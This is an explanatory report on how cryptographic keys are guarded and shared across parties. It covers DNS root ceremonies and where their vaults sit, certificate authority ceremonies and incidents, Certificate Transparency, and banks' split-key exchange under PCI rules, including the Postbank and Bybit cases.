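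The location also gives the US government a say in who can attend. IANA lists 13 of the 14 Crypto Officers under other countries, so most of them probably need US permission to reach a ceremony. If the government refused entry to five of the seven officers at each site, the root would keep working, because the operator's emergency rules let its staff sign alone. An American company would then control the key without the foreign witnesses.

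Others wanted ICANN to do more than reconsider the location. Christopher Hawker's (2025) mailing-list post *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* called for moving one vault to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. He read section 4.2(b) as prohibiting this and urged network operators to ask for a change to the contract.

The review team ruled Michaelson's request out of scope and said it would pass the request to ICANN's board, according to a draft of ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review* (2025). This was a narrow reading of the team's task. ICANN's bylaws required the team to consider whether the contract needed amending to serve "the community at large", and the team reviewed the contract clause by clause, writing "No findings" beside section 4.2.

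The request became vaguer as it moved through ICANN. In May 2025, an ICANN summary said it concerned "practices related to the Hardware Security Module" and did not mention where the modules were. By July, it was just "HSM security" in the slides for one of the councils. On 14 September 2025, the board approved the review's four recommendations, none of which concerned location. A later status page, ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*, reports that work has started on "two comments" from the review, presumably including Michaelson's. The page does not announce any decision about a foreign site.

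The ceremonies have continued at the same two sites. Foley scheduled the February 2026 ceremony for El Segundo (*KSK Ceremony 60*, 2025) and the next one, in April, for Culpeper.

### What a foreign vault would change

A vault abroad would protect the root against the closure of both US sites. It would also help if the US closed its borders, provided that the new site had its own staff and officers. In the spring of 2020, the operator could not have used a vault in Singapore that had no local staff. Nobody may be a Crypto Officer at two sites, so a third site would need seven more officers, as well as at least eight staff, two for each of the four positions.

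But each new host government would gain power over the key. The obvious way to obtain a signature is to force the operator's staff to cooperate. A government that controlled the building might not need their help, because the HSMs and the officers' cards are in the same safe room and the PIN is public. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | Could the US stop signing by closing buildings? | Governments with a working key on their territory | Could a US court give the operator orders? |
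|---|---|---|---|
| Both vaults in the US, as now | Yes | The US | Yes |
| One vault abroad, moved or added | No | The US and the new host | Yes |
| A foreign operator with no US vault | No | The new host or hosts | Not easily, though it could give orders to ICANN, which chooses the operator |
| Several operators with their own keys, as in the 2007 plan | Not if one of them is abroad | Every operator's host | Only to operators in the US |

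Moving one vault abroad would therefore make the key harder to block or destroy, but not harder to misuse. If the US government wanted a secret signature, it could still go to the vault that remained in the United States. It might not even need a vault, because it could order Verisign, which holds the zone-signing key (ZSK), to forge answers that resolvers would accept.

If ICANN wanted a vault abroad, the best time to set it up would be when it next creates a key, which it plans to do in April 2027. Staff would have to carry an encrypted copy of the key across a border, where customs officers might insist on opening the bag. If they did, ICANN could easily discard the new key because no resolver would rely on it yet.

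ICANN may also have a diplomatic reason to avoid the subject. The contract does not require ICANN to ask the US government for permission, and asking would suggest to other governments that it needs permission.

### Could the role move abroad?

A foreign organisation could in principle take over the whole operation. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Termination Plan* (2025) explains how PTI would hand over to a successor. ICANN would choose the successor, which would build its own facilities and recruit its own staff. The plan doesn't specify a country. Section 4.2 applies to PTI, so ICANN could leave the US requirements out of its contract with a new operator.

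The successor would create its own KSK rather than receive the existing private key. It would bring its equipment to one of PTI's signing ceremonies, where PTI would use the old key to sign a set of keys that included the new one. Resolvers would then learn the new key as they do in any rollover. Once ICANN had confirmed that the successor's systems worked, PTI would have to destroy the old private key.

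This is a good model for organisations that distrust each other. The successor does not have to trust PTI's machines or wonder who else has a copy of the new key. Even a secret copy of the old key would be of little use to PTI once resolvers had seen the notice revoking it.

The termination plan would work well if ICANN decided to move the role in peacetime, but not if the host state wanted to keep it, because the handover depends on PTI's cooperation. If the US government seized both vaults or ordered PTI not to help, the successor would have to persuade resolver operators to install its key by hand. The plan requires 30 days' notice, but a real handover would take much longer. In the latest rollover, 21 months passed between the new key's first appearance in the root zone and the switch to it.

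### Ukraine's request

The clearest example of a government pressuring ICANN came on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, wrote to ICANN asking it to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, help cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Russia.

Göran Marby, ICANN's president, refused on 2 March. He replied that ICANN's task was to keep the internet working, and that it had to stay neutral and could not impose sanctions. The policies for country domains did not allow ICANN to disconnect one on its own initiative. It had no power to cancel certificates, and many independent organisations ran the root servers.

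ICANN turned down Ukraine's request even though Ukraine had widespread sympathy, including in the United States, and many companies were cutting ties with Russia. That is good evidence that a foreign government cannot change the root just by asking. It doesn't show how ICANN would respond to coercion, because Ukraine had no means of punishing a refusal. A government with a vault on its territory would have much more leverage.

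If ICANN had agreed, no one would have needed to open either vault. ICANN would have told Verisign to delete .ru from the root's list, and Verisign would have signed the shorter list with its ZSK. Resolvers would have stopped finding .ru addresses over about two days, as their stored copies expired. The Crypto Officers sign Verisign's keys a quarter in advance and never see the list, so they would have had no chance to refuse.

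The US government could demand the same thing with the force of law. Marby's reasons were enough to turn down a request, but ICANN would have to obey a valid US court order even if it conflicted with ICANN's own policies. Other governments could not appeal to a treaty, because none gives them any rights over the root, as an opinion article on CircleID points out.

American judges have considered one such demand. In *Weinstein v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), victims of terrorism who had won damages in US courts tried to collect by taking the country domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea from ICANN. The US government sided with ICANN. The appeals court assumed that the domains could count as property, but refused to hand them over because doing so would harm others who relied on the system. It did not find that the domains were beyond its reach. A country in a serious conflict with the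 United States could not rely on American courts or the American government to protect its interests in the same way.

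## How can people outside the room check what was done?

Outsiders can check most of what happens at a DNS root ceremony, because the operator publishes the film, scripts, logs and software. They have to rely on others to know what happens inside the hardware security modules and during the months between ceremonies. Certificate authorities (CAs) publish much less about their ceremonies and rely on an auditor they choose, but public logs let outsiders see much of what a CA signs afterwards.

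### What the root publishes

Anyone can watch a root ceremony live, and a few people can arrange to observe in person. IANA recommends that observers read the draft script first so they know what should happen.

The record of IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), held in El Segundo on 11 February 2026, includes the annotated script and film from three audit cameras. It also includes logs from the signing program, the laptop and an HSM, and a copy of the laptop's operating system with its hash. The operator, which was introducing a backup HSM that day, also published the script and film of an HSM acceptance test.

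The records are most useful when someone compares them with one another. For example, a sceptic can download the operating system, compute its hash, and compare the result with the hash that staff check during the ceremony. Checking against the hash on the website is not enough, because an intruder who replaced the software there could replace the hash too.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still has to trust |
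|---|---|---|
| The KSK signed the root's current keys | Check the signature with the KSK's public half | That the public half is the genuine one |
| The staff followed the script | Watch the film beside the annotated script | That nothing important happened off camera |
| The laptop ran the published software | Inspect the software and compare hashes | The laptop's hardware |
| The HSM is the one used last time | Compare serial and bag numbers across ceremonies | That nobody can open and reseal a bag unnoticed |
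| The HSM works as its maker says | Look up its security certificate | The maker and those who tested the device |
| Nobody used the KSK between ceremonies | Compare bag numbers and read the HSM's log | The HSM's own log, the building's records and the auditor |

Even people in the room can only partly check the hardware security module (HSM). A keyholder at Culpeper explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the outside representatives do not handle the key material. They check serial numbers, which identify a device but don't show what is inside it, and opening the device could make it erase the key.

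An acceptance test cannot settle the question either. If a maker designed its HSMs to choose keys from a list that the maker could reproduce, the devices would pass their tests, make valid signatures and write normal logs, and the maker would still know the key. The root's participants rely on a US government standard to exclude this kind of flaw, but a rival of the United States might not accept that standard.

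### The yearly audit

An independent accounting firm checks what the cameras do not record. According to IANA's *Audit Programs*, it assesses whether the key system was available when needed and protected against unauthorised access, and whether its work was complete, accurate and authorised. In June 2026, IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the year to 30 November 2025, which means that every audit since the root's first ceremonies in 2010 has been clean.

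In an audit, an "exception" means that a control did not work as the operator claimed. An exception to a ceremony script is different, because the control has worked when the witness catches a slip and records it.

ICANN's audits sometimes find faults. ICANN (2024) reported four exceptions, the first in many years, in a separate audit of the systems that maintain its registries, and said it had fixed them all.

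Auditors test whether the operator followed its own rules, not whether those rules are good enough. The audit covering April 2020 was clean even though staff had signed without the Crypto Officers present, which newly revised rules allowed. The public also gets only a high-level report, and late. If someone had broken a rule in December 2024, the public would have waited 18 months for the audit result covering that month.

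Verisign has its own audit for the zone signing key. In the auditor's opinion, the company's controls were effective throughout 2025 (Verisign, 2026). The auditor warns against assuming that they will remain effective, because conditions may change or compliance may slip.

### What certificate authorities must do

The rules for CAs come from the CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers agree on common requirements. Under the September 2026 text from the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a CA that creates a root key must:

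- prepare a script and follow it;
- have a qualified auditor witness the whole process, or record all of it on video;
- obtain a report in which a qualified auditor gives an opinion on whether the CA followed its script and protected the key.

The same rules apply when a CA creates a key for a subordinate CA that another organisation runs. If the CA runs the subordinate itself, the script and the witness are only recommended. Every CA key requires a secure site, a certified HSM, dual control and split knowledge.

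A certificate authority (CA) can record the ceremony on video instead of having an auditor attend, and it need not publish the video. Outsiders usually see only the auditor's report, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, requires CAs to publish. Mozilla also requires audit statements covering the time from the key's creation until Firefox stops trusting it.

The auditor must be independent of the CA, know the technology, hold a licence or accreditation for the audit scheme, and carry at least a million dollars of liability insurance. But the CA chooses the auditor, so the auditor has a commercial reason to be lenient. A government CA may use an internal government audit scheme if its own policy requires one and the criteria are comparable and public, but this would do little to reassure a rival government.

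Auditors may also witness the destruction of keys. In 2020, GlobalSign, a certificate authority, had to destroy every copy of some keys because of a compliance fault. According to SearchSecurity, its staff travelled between three sites to do this in front of an auditor. The auditor could confirm that the copies GlobalSign presented were destroyed, but not that no other copies existed.

### A ceremony in Utah

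Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, created two new root keys in Utah on 3 September 2025. Nearly seven weeks earlier, Gable (2025) had posted drafts of all the planned certificates to a public mailing list, in *Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony*, and asked readers to find mistakes that the organisation's own checks had missed. A reviewer from another company, who was planning a similar ceremony, asked about one optional field, and Gable explained why the new roots left it out.

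A program produced the instructions for the real ceremony from the published drafts. Let's Encrypt's *Preview of our upcoming Root Ceremony* explains that the organisation's policy authority and security officers review, approve and then lock these instructions. Auditors observe the ceremony, and the organisation records it.

The auditor, the accounting firm BDO, says in its *Report of the Independent Accountant*, dated 30 September 2025, that it reviewed the script, watched every step, and tested the controls over the keys, including backup copies and passwords. Let's Encrypt's managers had asserted that they followed the script and protected the keys. In BDO's opinion, this assertion was "fairly stated, in all material respects".

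The wording is standard, and the auditor's opinion for another CA, in GoDaddy's *Root Key Generation Ceremony Report*, has much the same form. Readers learn that a professional firm was satisfied, but they can't follow what happened minute by minute, whereas people who watch the films of the root's ceremonies can.

Gable (2025) announced in *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* that the ceremony had produced the two roots and six intermediate CAs, whose keys are used for everyday signing. The old roots had also signed the new ones. This "cross-signing" lets a device that trusts only an old root accept certificates issued under a new one.

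Eight months after the ceremony, the cross-signed certificates turned out to lack a field that restricts what a certificate can be used for. The field had been compulsory since 15 June 2025 (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026), so the rule was already in force when the drafts came out. The omission was probably in those drafts, where neither the CA's software nor outside readers noticed it.

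The fault was easy to miss because the CA/Browser Forum merely recommends the field when one organisation owns both roots, while the policy of the Common CA Database, which several browser makers share, requires it.

BDO's opinion was correct about what it covered, which was the creation and protection of the keys. It listed only the two roots' own certificates, not the cross-signed ones. A ceremony that follows its script exactly can still produce a bad certificate if the script contains a mistake.

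Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates, then revoked the defective cross-signatures and made new ones. Websites' own certificates remained valid, although some site owners had to renew theirs to be sure older devices would accept them. According to Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13, 20th, and 27th* (2026), the organisation also delayed its general move to the new keys.

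### The wrong command

At an earlier ceremony, on 29 April 2024, staff at the certificate authority IdenTrust meant to create an intermediate certificate, but the operator mistyped an option in an in-house program. The program instead used one of IdenTrust's trusted root keys to sign a malformed new root certificate. A witness was present but did not notice the mistake until the certificate had been created.

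The operator realised the mistake and started a second ceremony five minutes later, which produced the intended certificate. IdenTrust reported the accident four days later on Mozilla's public incident tracker and revoked the malformed certificate on 7 May.

Martijn Katerbarg, who was outside the company, then pointed out that the intended certificate was also faulty because it contained a field that the rules forbid. IdenTrust confirmed this and revoked that certificate too. Its staff had tested the certificate two weeks before the ceremony, and the checking software had reported no errors.

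Katerbarg also asked why the staff had restarted so quickly with such a sensitive key. IdenTrust replied that the operator and the witness had paused to discuss the error and agreed on the correction. When the company proposed more training for witnesses, another commenter, Mathew Hodson, objected that these employees had surely been trained already, and asked for a technical safeguard. IdenTrust split its program into one for roots and one for intermediates, so that nobody has to choose between them during a ceremony.

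Commenters on the tracker suggested using a tool Let's Encrypt had published. Let's Encrypt's *ceremony* explains that the tool takes all its instructions from one file, so people can check that file in advance instead of many separate commands. IdenTrust looked at the tool and decided it would add little to the changes already made. The tool would probably have prevented the typing error, but it does not protect against a mistake in the file itself, as the Utah ceremony showed.

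### How faults come to light

Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* explains that anyone can open a case on the tracker. Competitors are among the most useful critics, because they know the rules and have a reason to look for faults. In 2025, for example, Certigna reported a fault in its certificates after Sectigo, a rival certificate authority, raised a concern.

Criticism from competitors can also lead to conflict. In *DigiCert*, another case on the tracker, Sectigo's general counsel, Holland, reported a letter from lawyers for the CA DigiCert. They expected Sectigo to stop its compliance chief from repeating certain statements about DigiCert on the tracker. Holland published the complaint there, which drew more attention to the dispute.

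Some faults appear only when somebody examines the internal records. During its yearly audit in 2026, the CA Certainly discovered that some or all of the expected log entries were missing for 5,868 certificates. It had issued them on 1 and 2 April in a capacity test, at 280 to 360 certificates a second, which was too fast for its logging system. The missing entries were part of the evidence that an auditor would use to check the certificates. Such gaps are hard for an outsider to detect because a CA's internal logs are private.

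### A safe key and an improper signature

In August 2026, the Japanese certificate authority (CA) SECOM reported that it had signed a certificate extending Chrome's trust to two CAs run by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. Google's rules required SECOM to notify Google and get its approval first, and SECOM had done neither. SECOM signed the certificate itself, so better protection against key theft would not have prevented this.

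A quorum helps only if some keyholders know that a signature is improper and are willing to refuse it. The CA/Browser Forum limits what a root key may sign, but an HSM does not check signatures against those rules. Even experts may disagree about them. In IdenTrust's case, one commenter argued that a CA may use an existing root key to make another root certificate, while Katerbarg argued that the permission covers only the original root.

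Improper signatures appear to be far more common than stolen keys. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* (Wilson, 2026) examined 141 incident reports and found that most problems did not come from weak cryptography or compromised keys. When certificate authorities issued bad certificates, the usual causes included missing checks and data-handling errors. One reader pointed out that cases involving keys might be in a non-public part of the tracker, so the review may understate theft.

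### Logs that anyone can read

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, is the web's defence against improper signatures. Before issuing a certificate for a website, a certificate authority (CA) sends a near-final version to several logs. Each log adds it to a public list and returns a signed timestamp, which the CA includes in the certificate. Chrome rejects certificates that lack these timestamps.

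Suppose a CA secretly issues a spy a certificate for a bank's website. Chrome rejects the certificate unless it has timestamps from public logs, and getting those timestamps puts the certificate in the logs, where the bank can find it. The logs therefore make it hard to keep a usable forgery secret, although they do not prevent the forgery and work only if somebody checks them.

The logs can also put the burden of proof on the CA. In a 2023 incident that Andrew Ayer describes in *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime*, Let's Encrypt logged one version of a certificate and issued a slightly different one. The rules treated the logged version as evidence that another certificate existed with the same serial number, and they forbid such duplicates. Let's Encrypt could not prove that this other certificate did not exist, so it had to revoke the one it had issued and report an incident.

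The system is weaker at the top of the hierarchy. The logs would probably have rejected IdenTrust's accidental root certificate because of how it was malformed. A commenter had to add it by hand to crt.sh, a public search site for certificates. Outsiders depend more on the CA to disclose mistakes like this one.

Google plans to build the public record into certificates. Under the design in Google (2026), a CA would sign a batch of certificates at once using a Merkle tree. The CA hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it signs. A website can show that its certificate belongs to the batch by supplying just one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a million certificates, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, compared with 2,420 bytes for one quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signature. If the batches are public, as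 today's logs are, a CA could not create a usable certificate without it appearing in the public record.

The DNS root has no equivalent of these logs. The films and scripts are good evidence of what the operator signed at each ceremony, but resolvers would also accept a KSK signature made in secret. If resolvers accepted only KSK signatures that appeared in a public log, the operator could not use a signature without disclosing it. But this would require changing resolver software around the world.

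### Removal from the trusted lists

Auditors can criticise a CA, but only browser makers can punish it effectively. Each browser relies on a list of trusted roots, and Microsoft, Google, Mozilla and Apple control the main lists. SearchSecurity reported that lax audits were among the reasons browser makers phased out thousands of certificates from Symantec's CA business in 2018.

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, of Taiwan, and Netlock, of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and no measurable progress after publicly reported incidents. Google's complaint was about how the companies had behaved over months and years, which no ceremony record would show. It did not accuse either company of losing a key or holding a bad ceremony.

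Google also limited the harm to websites. Chrome continued to accept certificates logged by the end of July 2025, so site owners could wait until those certificates expired before changing supplier. Visitors to sites with later certificates would see a full-page warning. The cut-off depended on the logs' timestamps rather than the dates the CAs wrote in the certificates, so the CAs could not evade it by backdating.

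Removal is not always a punishment, because Firefox also stops trusting old roots for websites on a timetable. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the date at 15 years after creation for roots made since April 2014.

The sanction can affect governments too. Google's instructions for finding affected websites list the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, among the issuers' names. A private American company could therefore make Chrome stop trusting new certificates issued in the cabinet's name for most users. Organisations could still choose to trust the CAs, but only on their own computers.

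Because there are many certificate authorities (CAs), browser makers can stop trusting one as a sanction. Its customers can buy certificates from another CA, and the rest of the web keeps working. Nobody can remove the DNS root's operator in this way without a replacement ready, because every resolver that checks signatures depends on the same root key.

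## How do banks that share no vault share a secret key?

Banks send the key in pieces. The first bank prints several strings of random digits, gives each to a different employee, and sends them by separate couriers to different employees of the second bank. The second bank combines the pieces only inside its HSM. Both banks then hold a complete working copy of the key. At the DNS root, by contrast, one operator holds the private key and everyone else needs only the public key.

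Banks need shared keys because people use cards away from home. Suppose a traveller from Brazil types a PIN into a cash machine in Japan. Only the Brazilian bank that issued the card can check the PIN, so the PIN has to pass through several organisations without any of their staff seeing it. The keypad encrypts the PIN, and the Japanese bank's HSM decrypts it, immediately re-encrypts it with a key the bank shares with the card network, and passes it on. The network's HSM does the same with a key the network shares with the Brazilian bank.

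Each link uses one secret key for both encrypting and decrypting, so the organisations at both ends must hold it, but neither will let the other's staff into its vault. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures v3.1* (2021), which contains the card industry's rules, requires each key to be unique to the two organisations that share it, so a thief who steals one key can read the traffic on only one link. A hundred banks would need 4,950 keys to link every pair directly, but only 100 to connect through one central network.

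### Sending the pieces

The sending bank creates the key in a hardware security module (HSM), which outputs it as two or more components, each as long as the key. Each component goes to one custodian, an employee who is responsible for it and may not see the other components.

The components are easiest to steal while they are being printed. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PTS PIN Security Requirements FAQs* (2021) call for a dedicated printer in a room that two people must enter together. Since 2020, the room has also needed an alarm that goes off if one person stays there alone for more than 30 seconds. Cameras record the room, and nobody who can enter it may have access to the server that stores the footage.

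Each custodian seals their component in an opaque, numbered, tamper-evident bag. The bags must travel by different channels, such as two courier companies. Using one company on different days is not enough, presumably because the same dishonest employee could open both bags. The sender reports the bag numbers separately so the receiving custodian can spot a substituted bag. If the banks confirm that somebody could have learned the whole key in transit, they must destroy the components and replace every key encrypted under that key.

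The rules also forbid dictating a component over the telephone, leaving it on voicemail, writing it in a manual or taping it to a machine. Assessors check a sample of cash machines for key values taped inside. The rules forbid even encrypted email unless a secure device has already encrypted the key, because otherwise the key would sit unencrypted in an ordinary computer's memory just before the email was encrypted.

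At the receiving bank, the custodians open their bags immediately before use, and each types in one component while the others look away. Two people must authorise the session. They also inspect the cables, since a small recorder between keypad and HSM could capture every component. Cameras must not be able to see what the custodians type, so a bank's film could never show outsiders the whole procedure. The DNS root's operator can film and publish its ceremonies because they never expose a secret.

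To confirm the result, both HSMs encrypt a block of zeros with the new key and display the first six hexadecimal digits of the output, called the check value. If the two keys differed, the digits would match by chance about once in 17 million cases. For AES, the current standard cipher, the calculation is slightly different and can give ten digits, which reduces the chance to about one in a trillion. Like the hash read aloud at a root ceremony, a check value lets people compare data that is too long or too secret to compare directly. Matching check values show that the two banks have the same key, but they don't rule out that someone else has a copy.

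Once the key works, the custodians normally destroy the paper. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI P2PE* (2021), a companion standard for encrypting card data, requires them to burn, pulp or cross-cut shred it. Someone who holds no part of the key must watch and sign an affidavit, which the bank keeps for at least two years.

### Why one component reveals nothing

The HSM can combine the components by exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Here is an example with an eight-bit key, though real keys have at least 112 bits.

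| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Component A | 1011 0010 |
| Component B | 0110 1011 |
| Key (A exclusive-or B) | 1101 1001 |

Someone who holds only component A knows nothing about the key. If component B were 1011 0010, the key would be 0000 0000. If B were 0100 1101, the key would be 1111 1111. Each of the 256 possible keys corresponds to exactly one value of B, and B is random, so all 256 are equally likely. With three components, someone who holds two of them also knows nothing about the key.

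Cutting the key in half would give one custodian 1101 and the other 1001. Each would know four of the eight bits and have only 16 keys left to try. The PIN rules illustrate the danger with a key of 16 hexadecimal digits cut into two halves of eight. DES, an older cipher, has keys of this length and uses 56 of their 64 bits. A computer that tests a million keys a second would need about 2,300 years to try them all, but less than five minutes if half the key were already known.

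Rebuilding a key by exclusive-or requires every component, whereas Shamir's method can work with some shares missing. Losing one component in the post hardly matters, because nobody relies on the key yet and the sender can make another. The loss would matter much more for a backup that had to last for decades.

Exclusive-or also lets two parties create a key together without trusting each other's random numbers. If one party's component is random and secret, the key is unpredictable even if the other party chose its component carelessly or in bad faith. This works only if neither party sees the other's component before choosing its own. A party that knew the other's component could enter the same string and force the key to be all zeros. Two rival states could make a key that neither had chosen, but they would still need to trust the machine that combined the components.

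### Who may hold the pieces

The P2PE standard's key rules, which the council aligned with its PIN rules, address two ways one person might gain control of a key that several people are supposed to guard.

A custodian who changes posts might collect enough shares over time to rebuild a key alone. If any two of three shares can rebuild the key, the bank must never give share B or C to an employee who once held share A, because that employee might have memorised or copied A. If the key needs three of five shares, one person may hold two, since a second person is still needed.

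A manager might also put pressure on the custodians. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's rules, custodians who could together rebuild a key may not all report directly to the same person. If a key has three components, at least two of the custodians need different managers. A manager who is also a custodian may not, together with his or her staff, hold enough components to rebuild the key. Assessors check this against the bank's organisation chart.

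Organisations too small to have enough managers get an exception. Their custodians must not report to one another, and must sign an agreement and be trained to refuse to share components with their manager and to report violations. This protection is much weaker because it relies on employees refusing their own boss.

Even the full rule covers only direct managers, so it does not make custodians independent of their common employer. A government could satisfy the rule by choosing one official from the foreign ministry and another from the defence ministry, and both would still take orders from the cabinet.

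Banks also choose custodians differently from the DNS root's operator, which brings in outsiders to reassure the public. A bank's custodians must be employees or contractors, and there should be as few as possible. Banks don't need to reassure the public about a PIN key, and each extra person who handles a component could leak it.

### The Postbank master key

Letting a complete key leave the HSM proved costly for Postbank, a state-owned South African bank that pays out social grants. In June 2020, the country's Sunday Times cited an internal security report that somebody had printed the bank's 36-digit master key, unencrypted, on ordinary paper at its old data centre in Pretoria in December 2018. The bank suspected its own employees.

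Between March and December 2019, the thieves used the key to get into accounts and make more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions. They took about 56 million rand, then worth $3.2 million, mostly through social grant cards.

Postbank had to replace about 12 million cards, including eight to ten million that people used to collect their grants. It expected this to cost more than a billion rand, or about $58 million, some 18 times what the thieves had taken.

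The cost was so high because the master key was at the top of the key hierarchy. Anyone who has a master key can uncover the keys it protects. The P2PE standard requires a bank to replace a compromised key and every key encrypted under it or derived from it, which at Postbank included the keys in customers' cards. Stealing a key for a single link between two banks would have done much less damage.

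A master key should never exist in readable form outside an HSM. Somebody was able to print this one whole, so split knowledge had already failed, and stronger encryption would have made no difference. Either custodians cooperated or one person could get at all the pieces.

The PCI Security Standards Council's PIN rules may not have applied to this key. *PCI PIN Security Requirements and Testing Procedures v2.0* (2014) covered acquiring institutions, which accept card payments, but exempted those that issue cards, and Postbank used the master key for cards it had issued. Version 3.0 had come out only four months before the printing. The council's *PIN Security* page still lists acquiring institutions as the intended audience.

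### Several approvers and one display

In February 2025, attackers took about $1.5 billion from a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without having to steal any of its keys. The wallet released funds only when several people approved, each with a separate key. The attackers had tampered with the web-based software on which the approvers reviewed transactions, so the approvers saw a routine transfer but signed a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

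A larger quorum would probably not have helped, because the additional approvers would have seen the same false display. The approvers were honest and held their own keys, but they all relied on one supplier's software to see what they were signing, so their checks were no more independent than one person's.

Two banks comparing check values are better protected because each calculates the value on its own HSM, so a false display at one bank would go unnoticed only if it matched the genuine value from the other. This comparison is easy because the two values should be identical, but people approving a transaction or a new rule for a monitoring device have to understand what it will do. To get the same protection, each approver would have to decode the request on equipment from a different supplier before signing.

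### How far have networks replaced couriers?

Once two banks share a key, they can use it to encrypt later keys and send them over a network instead of by courier. The shared key is then called a key-encryption key. If it leaks, the banks must not use it to send its replacement, because anyone with the leaked key could read the new one. They have to deliver the replacement another way.

Public-key cryptography can replace the courier for the first exchange too, a method called remote key distribution. The receiving HSM creates a key pair and sends out the public key. The sender's HSM encrypts the secret key with that public key, and only the receiving HSM can decrypt the result.

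An attacker on the network could substitute a different public key and read everything, as the plant's operator could with Sandia's second-generation seals. The PCI Security Standards Council therefore requires the banks to authenticate the public key, for example by using a certificate from a trusted certificate authority or by comparing a hash sent separately, such as by post. For cash machines and payment terminals, the authority's root certificate must be loaded directly into the device, not sent over the network after manufacture. Somebody still has to install this trust anchor by hand, but it can serve for exchanges with many parties. The authority's own key then needs the protection that each bank used to give its couriers' packages.

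With remote distribution, eavesdroppers could also record the encrypted key and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, a risk that an unopened bag avoids. Even without a quantum computer, the encryption may be weaker than the key it protects. The PIN rules normally require the encrypting key to be at least as strong as the key it encrypts, but an exception allows 2,048-bit RSA keys to encrypt some AES keys.

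The industry is moving away from handling unencrypted keys. ATM Marketplace's *PCI SSC updates PIN security standard* (2018) reported that version 3.0 of the rules would phase out the loading of unencrypted keys into payment devices. Since January 2023, banks have had to place the encrypted keys they exchange with card networks in "key blocks", which fix what each key may do, so a key for encrypting PINs cannot be used for anything else. The deadline for merchants' systems, terminals and cash machines was January 2025.

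Couriers are still allowed, and the 2021 rules describe their use in detail. Banks do not publish their key exchanges, so it is hard to say how many still use couriers, but companies can now buy remote distribution as an ordinary service. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Read Me First* (2025), a slide deck on a draft standard for key management, lists it among the services that assessors would check.

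According to *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026), by the German security firm usd, the council published the final standard in September 2026, but nobody could yet get certified under it in October. The council's slides describe a plan for the standard to eventually replace the PIN rules on key management, after an overlap of probably at least a year. But usd writes that the standard is not designed to replace existing requirements.

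### Renting a machine in someone else's building

A bank may also keep its keys in an HSM that a cloud company runs, and the cloud company may house the HSM in a third company's data centre. The council's FAQs set conditions for this arrangement and are a rare example of detailed rules for protecting a key from the owner of the building.

The data centre's staff must not have logins to the HSMs. The cloud company must install its own cameras and send the images to a server at a different site, so the building's owner cannot secretly erase them. Opening an equipment cabinet requires two people. If they work for the data centre, the cloud company must approve the purpose and time in advance, check their identities, and watch them while they work. The bank remains responsible for ensuring that all this happens.

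These measures would reveal much of what a host did to a machine, but they would not stop the host from cutting the power or taking the machine away. A data centre that did so would lose its customer, and the customer would probably win a lawsuit against it. If the host were a state, the film would be useful evidence, but there might be no court to hear the case.

### What holds the banks to their promises

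Each bank can use a shared secret key alone, and neither can see or control what the other does with it. If one bank leaks the key, criminals can read the PINs of the other bank's customers. The P2PE standard requires a bank that discovers a compromise to notify every organisation that shares or has shared the key, so each bank often depends on the other to admit its own failures.

Banks accept this because institutions above them hold them to common rules, and outside assessors test them. The council writes the rules, but card brands and other organisations that run compliance programmes decide who must follow them. When a payment device breaks the rules, the institution that sponsored it into the network is responsible, even if a shop owns the device. Visa's *Updates to PCI PIN Security Requirements* warns clients that they may face financial penalties ("non-compliance assessments") if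 their agents have not had the required inspections. A bank can also sue its partner for losses, and money usually covers the harm.

The strongest sanction is exclusion from the network. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia. The reason was political, not how Russian banks handled keys, but the suspension showed that the networks can cut off a whole country's banks. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked inside Russia, where a national system already processed domestic payments. Russia had built that system after earlier sanctions, so a country that expects exclusion can limit the effects.

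Rival states that shared a key would have no equivalent of a card network. If an agreement had only two members, expelling the one that cheated would end the agreement, which might be what it wanted. A state might also leak a key on purpose to discredit the evidence against it. Two banks that share a key have no such motive, since both lose money and customers if PINs leak and neither gains from the other's embarrassment.

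Under the 2014 edition of the council's banking rules, national, state or local law prevails wherever it conflicts with the requirements. If a government lawfully ordered a bank to hand over a shared key and keep quiet about it, the bank could obey without breaking the rules, and its partner abroad might never find out.

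## How have governments arranged keys that several of them rely on?

Each government keeps its own key for signing passports and shares only the public half, through a common directory. For tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, European governments rely on a single root key under the European Commission and also share a secret key. Engineers rather than governments ran the Yeti DNS testbed, an experimental copy of the DNS root, but it tested having independent signers in China, Japan and the United States vouch for the same list.

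### Passports without a common root

The chip in an electronic passport holds the owner's details and a digital signature from the issuing state. Each state has a top key, which certifies the keys that sign individual passports. A border computer in Kenya can check a Brazilian passport only if it has the genuine public half of Brazil's top key. Brazil signs the certificate for that key itself, so the border agency needs some other proof that the key is genuine.

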